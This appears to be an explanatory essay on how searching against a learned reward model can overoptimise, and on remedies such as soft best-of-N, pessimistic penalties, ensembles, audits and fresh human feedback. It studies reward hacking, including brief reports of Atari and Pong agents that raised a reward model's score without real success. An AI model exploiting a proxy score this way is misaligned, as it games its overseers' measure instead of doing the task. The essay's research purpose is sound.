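She should therefore let the program choose from batches of about 100 posters, not 5,000. Forty grades are enough to discover this here because the drop at the top is large. If posters within a band vary by about a point and her grades are off by about a point, each average of ten would typically be off by 0.4 points, so she could easily miss a drop from 8 to 7.5. If she needs only one poster, she can keep the best of the 40 she graded. The calculation is more useful when the program has to make many later choices without her.

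The paper justifies looking for a single stopping point with a theorem that any bounded true utility either moves in one direction as N grows or turns exactly once. This is too strong. Suppose the posters in the bottom half of the ranking are bad, those from the 50th to the 99th percentile are good, those from the 99th to the 99.99th are bad, and those above that are good. Best-of-7 then returns a good poster about 92% of the time, best-of-500 about 6%, and best-of-50,000 about 99%. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the weaker result that the best-of-N curve can't turn more often than *Q* does, which allows for this example. Stopping at the first decline is therefore the best choice when *Q* has a single peak, but otherwise it may miss a later improvement.

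The program can also keep N the same and choose less greedily. *Soft best-of-N* draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). If λ is 0, every candidate is equally likely, and if λ is very large, the program almost always picks the one with the highest score. With λ = 1 and three posters scoring 9.6, 9.0 and 7.0, it picks the first poster 62% of the time and the second 34%.

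In one test of these methods, the researchers made the proxy scores of 60,000 answers equal to their true scores, except in the top 5%, where they reversed the relationship. With a well-chosen λ, soft best-of-N did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates. The researchers also trained reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold model, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. When these models overoptimised, a tuned λ or N kept the gold score at or near its peak. When a proxy was harmful from the start, choosing at random worked best. However, the tuning used gold scores, which a designer, unlike a computer, can't supply in unlimited numbers.

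### Penalising distance from the generator

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, offer a way to search that doesn't become riskier as N grows. They start from the worst that best-of-N can do. It can make any candidate at most N times as likely as it was before. If the reward model's average squared error is ε² over ordinary candidates, its average squared error over the winners is therefore at most Nε², and its average error is at most

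√N × ε

If ε is 0.5 points, this is 1 point for best-of-4 and 5 points for best-of-100. It grows this fast only when the errors are concentrated in rare candidates with very high scores. Huang and colleagues prove that this can happen, and that best-of-N then does worse than a more careful method, even with the best choice of N.

The usual KL penalty can stay small despite such errors, as it did for the earlier generator that produced a one-in-a-million output 1% of the time. KL uses the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, while the *chi-squared divergence* uses the ratio itself. That output became 10,000 times as likely, so the chi-squared divergence is about 50, and a penalty on it would be large.

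Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, maximises the average proxy score minus β times this divergence. The solution multiplies each candidate's original probability by

max{0, (proxy score − λ) / β}

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the program chooses λ to make the new probabilities add up to 1. (This λ is a threshold, unlike the one in soft best-of-N.) Suppose the generator makes posters with proxy scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 equally often, and β is 1. Then λ is 6.33, and the program returns the 9 about 53% of the time, the 8 about 33%, the 7 about 13%, and the others never.

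Now suppose one poster in a million has a mistaken score of 100. The formula makes it about 94 times as likely, but its probability is still less than one in 10,000. A KL penalty with the same β would multiply probabilities by an exponential function of the score. With enough candidates, the program would then return the mistaken poster almost every time. With the chi-squared penalty, β limits how far any candidate's probability can rise, and drawing more candidates doesn't relax that limit.

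The researchers compared the pessimistic method with best-of-8,192 on mathematics and science questions, where the true score is whether the answer is correct. With the smallest of four reward models and grade-school maths problems, best-of-N lowered a small language model's accuracy by 5.6% relative to an unaided answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error, and the researchers had picked the best β for each combination. The pessimistic method seems to protect against a poor reward model with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't seem to get much more out of a good one.

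### Pessimistic scores and several models

A penalty on distance lowers the scores of all unusual candidates. If the program has an uncertainty estimate for each candidate, it can be more selective by subtracting a multiple of that uncertainty from the proxy score. Suppose poster A scores 9.6, give or take 2, and poster B scores 9.0, give or take 0.5. Subtracting the uncertainty once leaves 7.6 for A and 8.5 for B, so the program picks B.

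An ensemble can provide this estimate, and averaging its members' scores also reduces the error. How much it helps depends on how similar their mistakes are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the formula for J models whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

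Averaging five models reduces the error variance from σ² to a fifth of that if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6σ², about the same as averaging 1.7 independent models, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5σ².

Averaging the models' scores cancels only the mistakes that differ between models. If every model gives 2 points too many to posters with a paper texture, the average is also 2 points too high. Subtracting the models' disagreement doesn't help either, because they all agree about the bonus. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the models' scores alone can reveal such a shared error. The scores would be the same if the designer really did value texture at 2 points, so distinguishing the two cases requires a judgement from outside the ensemble.

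A search then exploits whatever error remains. If *v* is the variance of the average error and its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overestimate of the winner among N candidates, leaving aside any error common to all of them, is at most

√(2*v* log N)

With σ = 1 and N = 5,000, this limit is 4.1 points for one model and 3.2 for five models with ρ = 0.5. Adding more models would never bring it below 2.9.

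Afrin and Shihab found that the errors of real reward models are so correlated that averaging four models from three families helped only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four. Using four models instead of one reduced the overestimate of the winning candidate's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 with one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The quality lost by not picking the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

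In a more careful test, five reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Averaging their scores raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points over the typical single model (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). Taking the lowest of the five scores, penalising disagreement, and weighting the models by how their errors correlate all did about as well as the plain average. The model that wrote the answers rarely solved these problems, so the test could have missed moderate differences.

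It helps to build an ensemble from models that differ in more than their random seeds. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work in which ensembles whose members had different pretraining withstood optimisation better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, although all members shared some failures. For the designer, even a varied ensemble would learn from the same 40 grades, including the mistakes in them.

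### Checking the top of the ranking

The models can't detect errors they share, so a person has to look at the candidates. Those near the top are the most useful to look at, because the others rarely win. With N = 64, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of the ranking.

Gui and colleagues turned this into a simple audit. They used public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering 65 combinations of five tasks with checkable answers and 13 reward models. On half of the prompts, they compared the share of correct answers among the reward model's top four with the share among all 32. If the top four had the lower share, they capped N at whichever value worked best on those prompts. Otherwise they left N at 32. They tested the decision on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

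The top four were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all in a programming task. In those six, the cap raised the share of correct picks on the held-out prompts by 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.8). Soft best-of-N with a tuned setting gained about as much. In four of the six, the best N was 1, so any search made the picks worse. The incorrect programs near the top tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more often included a description of what the code was meant to do.

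The audit was also good at identifying where a cap would help. Given one case in which the cap clearly improved the held-out results and one in which it didn't, the audit rates the first as riskier 98.3% of the time. Ordinary pairwise accuracy does so 97.2% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. In all six bad combinations, the reward model ordered fewer than 54% of pairs correctly, so a standard test would already have cast doubt on it. The advantage of checking the answers with the highest proxy scores is that it also helps to choose N. Using only the spread of those scores, without checking any answers, did worse than guessing.

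The audit takes fewer judgements than measuring a full curve, but Gui and colleagues still had correctness labels for about 250 prompts in each half. The designer has only one brief and no correctness labels. She could grade the top 20 posters and 20 random ones without knowing which are which. If her grading errors and the posters' utilities each have a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between the two average grades would have a standard error of about 0.45 points. That would be enough to notice that the top posters were a point worse than the random ones, but not to find the best N precisely.

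A good result from a small search doesn't justify a larger one. Suppose the reward model is reliable except for one poster in 10,000, which is terrible but gets the highest score. Best-of-32 would return such a poster about 0.3% of the time, so an audit with 32 candidates would almost certainly miss the problem. Best-of-5,000 would return one 39% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of candidates can rule out a decline at a larger N.

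The result also depends on where the candidates come from. On the programming task, the answers that one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored highest were 13 percentage points better than average when Llama 3 wrote the candidates, and 13 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. An evolutionary search makes new posters in every round, so an audit of the original 5,000 would soon be out of date.

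## Does fresh feedback during the search keep it on course?

The designer could grade a few new posters after each round of an evolutionary search, rather than auditing the reward model only once, and the program could refit the model before the next round. Her grades would then cover the kinds of posters the search is producing, where the model is most likely to be wrong.

Take the earlier example in which the designer likes posters best at 30% text, but a linear model fitted to her grades at 10%, 20% and 30% predicts that more text is always better. Suppose the generator can make posters with 0% to 50% text. In each round she grades the poster with the highest proxy score, without error, and the program refits the line:

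| Round | Text on the top-scoring poster | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0% | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 50% | 7.0 | 5.5 |

Each grade corrects the mistake the search has just found. But a straight line can't peak in the middle, so the model becomes wrong somewhere else, and in round 3 the search returns to a poster she has already marked down. A model with a squared term could fit all her grades and put the peak at 30%.

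Fresh grades help that model a lot. If her grades were off by about a point, a curve fitted to one grade at each of the first three amounts of text would typically misjudge the 50% poster by about 10 points. Grading that poster once would cut the error to about 1 point. Fresh feedback can therefore supply missing data, but it can't make up for a model that is too simple.

The designer still has the 30% poster, which is worth 7.5. As long as she keeps the best poster so far, a bad suggestion only wastes some of her time. We should therefore judge these methods by the candidate the person finally chooses, rather than by the average quality of the suggestions or how well the model predicts their answers.

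### A duel, an update and the next duel

In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) named the version of this cycle that uses comparisons, which they call duels. The usual form starts with a Gaussian process over utility.

Suppose every poster's estimated utility starts at 5, give or take 1, and the designer misjudges each poster by about a point in each duel. If poster A beats poster B, A's estimate rises to 5.4 and B's falls to 4.6. The uncertainty about A falls only from 1 to 0.92, so the program needs many duels. But each duel also provides information about posters that weren't in it. A third poster, whose utility has a correlation of 0.8 with A's and none with B's, rises to 5.3 even though the designer has never seen it.

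The program then has to choose the next duel. González and colleagues model pairs directly, predicting the chance that one candidate beats another, and rate each candidate by its average chance of beating a random opponent. The rule that worked best in their tests picks the two candidates separately:

1. Draw one plausible version of the person's preferences from the model, and take the candidate with the highest average chance of winning under that version.
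2. Give it the opponent against which its chance of winning is most uncertain.

The person judges the duel, the program refits the model, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the program returns the candidate with the highest average chance of winning. Because of the random draw in the first step, the program sometimes tries candidates that don't currently look best. Greedier rules tended to settle too early on one region.

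In simulations with 200 duels, this method found better candidates than the alternatives. In a 4,000-duel run on one test problem, a method that learned about each candidate separately did not improve until it had tried hundreds of them. But the candidates had only one or two adjustable settings, and no person judged the duels.

Comparing two new candidates also requires making and judging both. In *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoid this by comparing each new candidate with the previous one. They consider every utility function that fits the answers almost as well as the best-fitting one, and choose the candidate that could have the largest advantage over the previous one under any of these functions. They prove an upper bound on the total shortfall of the candidates tried, and give a rule for reporting the best one, which may not be the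 last. The proof assumes that the person's utility stays fixed and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Asking about candidates nobody has made yet

Testing a candidate can take days. A company comparing versions of a website, for instance, may need to run a trial to learn which is better. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) uses two models to make better use of the person's time. One predicts a design's measurable outcomes, and the other predicts how much the person would like those outcomes.

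The method alternates between two stages. In an experiment stage, the program tests a batch of designs and updates the first model. In a question stage, the person compares pairs of outcomes and the program updates the second model. The outcomes in a question can be hypothetical, so the person can answer many questions without waiting for more tests. After the last experiment, the person picks a favourite from all the tested designs.

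They choose the pair that maximises the expected utility of the better of the two. In the earlier example, one poster is worth 9 if the designer cares about pictures and 5 if she cares about lettering, and the other is worth the reverse. Each has an expected utility of 7, but the better of the two is always worth 9. Two posters worth 8 in both cases have a higher average, but the better one is worth only 8, so the program asks about the first pair. Lin and colleagues prove that if the person never makes mistakes, a pair chosen this way also gives the largest expected improvement in the final decision.

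The pairs need to be realistic. When the program chose from every combination of outcomes within a broad range, it wasted questions on combinations that no design could achieve, and its picks were worse. It did better when it chose from outcomes that the first model predicted were achievable.

Lin and colleagues then tested how much spreading out the questions helps. Simulated people, who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, made 75 comparisons, either in one session after the first batch of experiments or in three sessions of 25 between batches. The best design from the new method was about equally good either way, but ordinary preferential Bayesian optimisation did much better with three sessions.

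A likely reason is that the ordinary method can collect feedback only on designs that someone has already tested, so the search has to reach a new region first. The new method can collect feedback on a region before the search gets there. Fresh feedback therefore matters most when the first questions couldn't have covered the candidates that the search finds later. The designer is in this situation because her 40 posters all came from the original pile.

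### Trials with a robot and an exoskeleton

Most tests of these methods use a formula in place of a person. In *How to Capture Human Preference*, De Witte, Taets and colleagues (2025) had a human expert tune a robot arm that pushed a block to a target. The program adjusted four settings of the robot's controller, and in each duel the expert watched two pushes and chose the better one. Each run had 15 duels (30 pushes), two of them random and 13 chosen by the program. The researchers did three runs with each of three acquisition rules.

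The paper reports that the method tuned the robot to the expert's satisfaction. The robot finished the push in about 6 seconds with the best settings in the study, but ran out of time after about 20 seconds with one poor choice of settings.

The expert also tried to define a good push as a weighted sum of time, distance from the target and abrupt sideways movement. The expert's choices in the duels didn't match this formula, so the researchers changed the weights to favour accuracy and smoothness over speed, but the new formula still contradicted some of the choices. This is a good reason to ask for judgements instead of a formula, but it weakens the paper's comparison of the three acquisition rules, because the researchers used the revised formula to rank them.

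De Witte and colleagues also fitted one model to all 135 duels, stopped updating it, and used ordinary Bayesian optimisation to search for the settings it scored highest. These settings scored higher under the model than those from the original runs, as expected from a search that optimises those scores. The researchers then tried the settings on the real robot, and the expert's impressions agreed with the model. A frozen model was apparently good enough here, perhaps because the 135 duels covered the four settings fairly well. But the expert's impressions are weaker evidence than duels against the best earlier settings would have been.

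The trials also had practical problems. One acquisition rule often proposed settings close to the current best, which limited exploration, and some runs kept proposing the extreme value of one setting. De Witte and colleagues argue that studies should count experiments rather than duels, because a duel between two new candidates takes two pushes.

By that measure, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) used people's time more efficiently. Six able-bodied volunteers wore a motorised frame that moved their legs, and a program called LineCoSpar adjusted six features of the gait, such as step length. Users compared each new gait with the previous one, so 30 gaits gave up to 29 comparisons, instead of the 15 they would give in separate pairs. Users could also suggest a change, such as shorter steps,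 which the program recorded as a preference for the changed gait. The walking took about an hour per person.

Six features with ten levels each would give a million possible gaits. An earlier version of the program, in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019), updated its estimates for every possible gait after each answer, which was practical for only one or two features. LineCoSpar updates its estimates only for the gaits it has already tried and those on a random line through the gait it currently estimates to be best. Each line is quick to search, and changing lines lets the program explore all six features.

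After the 30 trials, each user compared the program's chosen gait with four random ones, without knowing that the test phase had begun. The chosen gait won 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four users preferred it every time, one preferred it three times, and one preferred it only once.

A success rate of 83% is well above chance, but random gaits are easy to beat. If users never made mistakes, a gait better than 83% of the alternatives would do as well on average. The result shows that the chosen gaits were good, but not that they were close to the best. It also doesn't show whether the last 15 trials improved on the first 15. Testing that would require comparing the chosen gaits with ones the program had rated highly earlier.

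The trials also support learning from each user separately. Tucker and colleagues tested a formula for a comfortable gait on each of six users after fitting it to the other five users' choices. It predicted most choices correctly for five users but only 12.5% for the sixth, who preferred a different kind of balance.

### Letting the person do the selection

In *interactive evolution*, a person does the selection in an evolutionary search. The program shows a dozen or so candidates, the person picks which to breed, and the next screen shows their offspring. The search doesn't need a reward model, so it has no proxy score to exploit, but a person has to judge every generation. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, cite an estimate that a session typically lasts only 10 to 20 generations before the person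 tires.

People can also recognise a promising candidate that isn't yet good. On Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures and build on one another's work, users reached an image of a skull in 74 generations. Woolley and Stanley tried to recreate it automatically by rewarding similarity to the finished skull. All twenty attempts failed, despite running for 30,000 generations each, probably because the pictures that led to the skull didn't look much like one. A reward model trained on finished posters could similarly discard an odd poster that the designer would want to develop.

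After each selection, the person using Woolley and Stanley's program can have it breed the next screen of candidates directly, try to optimise the selected candidates for a stated goal, or run a *novelty search*, which looks for candidates unlike any found so far. The novelty search does most of the exploring, and the person decides which results are worth pursuing.

Six users tested the program by evolving controllers that drive a simulated robot through a maze. The table gives the average number of controllers the search tried before one succeeded, over 30 runs per maze:

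| Search method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Person with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Automatic, rewarded for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Automatic, rewarded for getting closer to the exit | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

Users made about 30 choices per run, and the runs took five to seven minutes on average. The third method needed more than three times as many attempts even though it was rewarded for following the correct route, so users' ability to see the maze probably doesn't fully explain their advantage.

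The experiment shows that a few dozen choices can save tens of thousands of automatic evaluations. But everyone agreed that the robot succeeded if it reached the exit, and the users already knew how evolutionary algorithms work. Choosing a poster is a matter of taste, and the designer has no such test for when she has finished.

### How her choices can narrow what she sees

Selection reduces variety even in features the designer doesn't care about. Suppose a screen shows six blue posters and six red ones, and the designer is indifferent to colour. She picks two parents for their pictures, and each of the 12 offspring copies the colour of one parent at random. There is a 45% chance that both parents have the same colour, in which case every later poster will have it too. If they differ, the next pair has a 50% chance of matching, as does each pair after that until one matches. After five selections,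 the chance that only one colour remains is 97%.

This accident could then lead a reward model fitted to her choices to predict that she prefers blue, when she kept choosing blue posters only because there were no others. If the program used that model to fill the next screen, it would probably not bring red back.

Alvarez and Font (2020), in *Learning the Designer's Preferences to Drive Evolution*, built a model of this kind into a tool for designing rooms in video game dungeons. The tool suggests rooms in a grid, and the designer can adopt one at any time. The program then gives the adopted room a preference value of 1, takes off 0.2 for each step away from it in the grid, and trains a small neural network on up to 625 rooms labelled this way. The next suggestions depend on a weighted sum (in the paper's printed formula, both terms have the same weight, which seems to be a misprint):

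score = (1 − *w*) × original quality score + *w* × predicted preference

*w* = min(confidence × test accuracy, 0.5)

For instance, if the network's confidence is 0.8 and its test accuracy is 0.5, its weight is 0.4. This sensibly gives a poor model little influence, and even the best model never outweighs the original score. But test accuracy doesn't measure whether the designer agrees with the labels. The program labels the test rooms by the same grid rule, so high accuracy means only that the network has learned that rule. Two nearly identical rooms can also get very different labels if they are far apart in the grid.

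Fifteen game design students tried the tool. They made 105 rooms but adopted suggestions only 43 times, which Alvarez and Font acknowledge is too few for firm conclusions. The students tended to use suggestions as intermediate steps toward a room they had in mind, so adopting one didn't mean they liked it as a finished room. Their aims also sometimes shifted between training sessions.

A simple way to preserve variety is to reserve part of every screen for randomly chosen posters. If two of the 12 posters always came at random from the original pile, half of which is red, the designer would see at least one red poster on three screens out of four, and could show by her choices whether colour matters to her. Dutta, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation* that staying involved in this way lets a person correct wrong assumptions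 early, but they also warn that the system could influence what the person wants.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Reinforcement learning researchers noticed early that a reward model needs fresh human feedback during training. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected all the feedback at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them. In some games, the agents' score from the reward model rose while their actual game score stayed poor. When annotators gave feedback throughout training, they could mark down such behaviour as it appeared.

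Chatbot developers adopted the same practice. While training its 2023 chatbot Llama 2, Meta collected human comparisons in weekly batches, using answers written by the newest version of the chatbot. Its researchers explained that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade if it isn't trained on outputs from the latest version.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* studied this process over four rounds. In each round, a small chatbot answered 1,000 prompts twice, a gold reward model picked the better answer to each prompt, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new chatbot. They varied which comparisons the reward model learned from and which version of the chatbot they trained further.

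In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the chatbot had moved far from its starting point, at a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero even at that distance if the researchers restarted from the original chatbot in every round. This was true even when the reward model learned only from the latest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round. So at least part of the improvement came from which responses were compared, rather than from the number of comparisons.

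Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked best. A random sample of 1,000 from the pool did only slightly better than the latest 1,000, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having four times as much data. The main experiments didn't include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the original chatbot, so they can't show how much it helps to spread the same number of comparisons over the search.

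Retraining the reward model doesn't repair a chatbot that has already gone wrong. When the researchers continued each round from the previous chatbot instead of restarting, its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Continued training had made its answers less varied, so a better reward model had less to select from. Starting partway between the old and new versions helped on average, but it didn't rescue the worst cases. This gives the designer a reason to restart the evolutionary search from the original pile after refitting the model, rather than from last night's posters.

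The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. One reason is that the reward model's scores were already closer to the gold model's, which left less to correct. But each round also corrects the reward model only on answers like those the previous chatbot gave. In every round, the gap between the two models' scores grew again once the new chatbot moved beyond the answers in the latest comparisons.

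More rounds also can't correct errors that the judge doesn't notice, such as a wrong date in small print. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that a generator and its evaluator can end up with the same blind spots as they adapt to each other, instead of removing them. The iterated experiment couldn't reveal such blind spots, because its judge was a gold model.

### Checking progress with blind duels

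Neither rising proxy scores nor a better fit to the designer's latest answers shows that the posters are improving. A more direct check is to compare the current best with earlier candidates:

1. Save the best candidate from each round, including the best of the original 40.
2. Show the latest one beside an earlier one in random order, without saying which is which or giving their proxy scores. Mix these duels in with the ordinary questions.
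3. Keep the answers out of training, and don't use them to choose which candidates to save.
4. Compare the latest candidate's share of wins with the 50% we would expect if the search had stopped helping.

The third step guards against the winner's curse by using new duels, which don't have this bias. If eight equally good posters each face four equally good opponents, there is a 40% chance that at least one wins all four by luck.

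The number of duels required depends on how large an improvement we want to detect. The table assumes independent duels, a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

| True win rate of the latest candidate | Duels required |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 75% | 29 |
| 80% | 20 |

The same numbers apply to losses, so it takes 194 duels to detect that the latest candidate wins only 40% of the time. This is manageable for a chatbot, because each duel can use a different prompt. But as gains diminish, the latest version's win rate against the previous one approaches 50%, so detecting a difference takes far more duels. Comparing the latest version with one from several rounds earlier makes a real improvement easier to detect.

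Errors in the answers also limit the win rate, which can't exceed 80% if a person's choices are right 80% of the time. The designer also has only one brief, and if she compared the same two posters 20 times, she would soon be answering from memory.

### What the designer can do with 30 answers

Suppose the designer can give 30 answers. If she used them all for blind duels, the latest poster would have to win at least 21 for the result to be statistically significant, and she would have none left to guide the search.

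But she only needs to choose a poster, not prove that the method works. If she picks the better of two posters 80% of the time, the majority of five independent comparisons will be right 94% of the time. When the posters are so similar that she is right less often, a mistake also matters less.

She could therefore use 24 answers to guide the search, in three rounds of eight. In each round, she would judge posters the search had just found, plus one or two random ones, and the program would then refit the model and restart from the original pile. The trials suggest this could be enough if the program adjusts only a few features. The robot had four settings and 15 duels per run, and the exoskeleton had six settings and at most 29 duels, plus the users' suggestions. With dozens of features, 24 answers would leave most of them undetermined, so she would do better to keep the search small.

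That leaves six answers. She could use five to compare the final poster with the best of her original 40, preferably on different days so that she doesn't just repeat her earlier answer. If the new poster loses most of these comparisons, she should use the old one. The last answer is best used to read the winner in full before it goes to print and check for mistakes such as a wrong date.

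## Do the person's preferences change while the search runs?

On Monday, the designer gave several of her original posters an 8. By Thursday, she has seen three rounds of better posters. She would now give Monday's posters a 5, but the reward model still predicts an 8.

So far we have assumed that her true utility stays fixed, so any wrong prediction was an error in the model, and more answers can correct such errors. Here the model predicts Monday's grades perfectly, but those grades no longer match her preferences. More answers will help only if the program has a way to relate the old ones to the new ones.

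To see what might have moved, we can add the time *t* to the earlier formula for scores:

score = *a*ₜ + *b*ₜ × *u*ₜ(*x*) + error

| What happens to the designer | What changes in the formula | What she does when old posters come back |
|---|---|---|
| She gets tired | The error grows | Her grades scatter more, in no particular direction |
| She uses the scale differently | *a* or *b* | The grades move together, and the order stays the same |
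| She contrasts each poster with the last few | *a*, briefly | Grades fall after good posters and recover after bad ones |
| She learns what she wants | *u* | The order changes |
| The program influences what she wants | *u* | The order changes |

We can't tell from her answers whether she was learning what she likes or being influenced by the program. For that, we would have to know how her taste would have developed if she had looked through posters without the program.

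### Preferences that form during the questions

Psychologists have long doubted that people already have a complete list of preferences. In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often construct a preference while answering the question. He opens with three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third, whose view Slovic shares, says they "ain't nothing" until he calls them.

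His main evidence is the preference reversals between choosing and pricing described earlier. In one study, visitors to a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets worth the same on average and also set a selling price for each. Of the people who chose the bet with the better chance of winning, 87% set a higher price on the other. Two economists then tried to discredit the finding with experiments that had better incentives and economists in charge, but the reversals persisted.

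In another example, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% of them would have picked the programme that saved more lives.

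If Slovic is right, the designer may not have a fully formed preference until something makes her think about the choice. But he limits the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Later experimenters also eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which suggests that preferences can become stable.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) studied how this happens in *Constructing Stable Preferences*. They paid 84 students to listen to unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and payment. Some students began by reading descriptions of the noises, and others also heard them. Two more groups chose between pairs of noises, but one of these groups always had a plainly worse option in each pair. Preferences stabilised fastest in the group that had to make real trade-offs. The designer might therefore give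 more useful grades if she first made a few difficult comparisons, such as between a striking picture and beautiful lettering.

### Fatigue

Interactive evolution usually tires people out within 10 to 20 generations. With 20 pictures per screen, that is 200 to 400 judgements. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers, including attempts to reduce this work. Pallez, Collard and colleagues (2007) later added an eye-tracker, but applied it to a toy problem.

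Takagi also reports that people's judgements fluctuate over time, but that the fluctuations had little effect on the search in simulations based on measurements of them. One likely reason is that the person only has to pick the better candidates on the current screen. Someone who becomes stricter between screens will still pick the same ones. But that change in strictness can distort a reward model fitted to grades from many screens.

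Fatigue also makes a lack of feedback harder to interpret. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, note that people who train a program tend to give less feedback over time. They may be tired, or they may see less to correct.

### The same behaviour, praised and then punished

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge an action on its own merits. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, and rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. The researchers scripted the dog to be bad (it crossed the forbidden squares), alright (it avoided them but took a detour) or good (it took the best route) for the first two rounds. In the third round, they scripted every dog to take the detour.

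| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average response to the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The dog's first step was identical in all three cases, and so were the instructions about what to want. People praised this step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise, so they seem to have been commenting on the dog's progress. Their response was at least as negative after alright behaviour as after good behaviour, though the difference was not statistically significant. A simple contrast with the previous round would have made it most negative after good behaviour.

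MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with the *advantage function* from reinforcement learning:

advantage = value of this action − average value of what the learner does now

If the designer graded this way, a poster with a utility of 7 would be 2 points above average on a screen that averaged 5 and 1 point below average on a screen that averaged 8, even if her taste had not changed.

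They built a learning algorithm, COACH, for this kind of feedback. But knowing why the scores move doesn't solve the whole problem. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version converges.

### Learning what to look for

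Sometimes the person's idea of a good candidate changes during the search. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners build automatic checks for a language model's output. The model's task, supplied by the researchers, was to extract names from 100 tweets. The practitioners listed their criteria, marked some outputs as good or bad, and saw which automatic checks agreed with their marks.

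Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two people at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most entries were proper nouns. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

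One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. This is a problem for measuring drift by repeating questions. A designer who remembers giving a poster an 8 may give it another 8 to match her first answer, even if her preference has changed, and the program will detect no change.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. Hoeffler and Ariely found that preferences do settle, but their noises all came from the same narrow range. A search keeps producing new kinds of candidate, so the designer may keep discovering things to care about. Shankar and colleagues studied nine people in sessions of about an hour, which is enough to show that drift happens but not how fast. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues gives some numerical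 evidence, since its models got worse at predicting the least stable people as they answered more questions.

### What pooling does to a regression model

Lambert points out that drifting preferences are a problem for the usual practice of collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly. A small example shows how bad it can get. Suppose the designer likes large pictures, and the search has been making the pictures larger. Between Monday and Thursday her standards rise by 3 points:

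| Picture's share of the poster | Monday's grade | Thursday's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | |
| 40% | 8 | |
| 50% | 9 | 6 |
| 60% | | 7 |
| 70% | | 8 |

On either day, she gives 1 more point for every additional 10 percentage points of picture. A straight line fitted to all six grades rises by only 0.1 points for the same increase. It predicts 7.4 for the 40% poster and 7.7 for the 70% poster, but she would now give them 5 and 8. If her standards had risen by 4 points, the line would slope downward, and the search would start shrinking the pictures.

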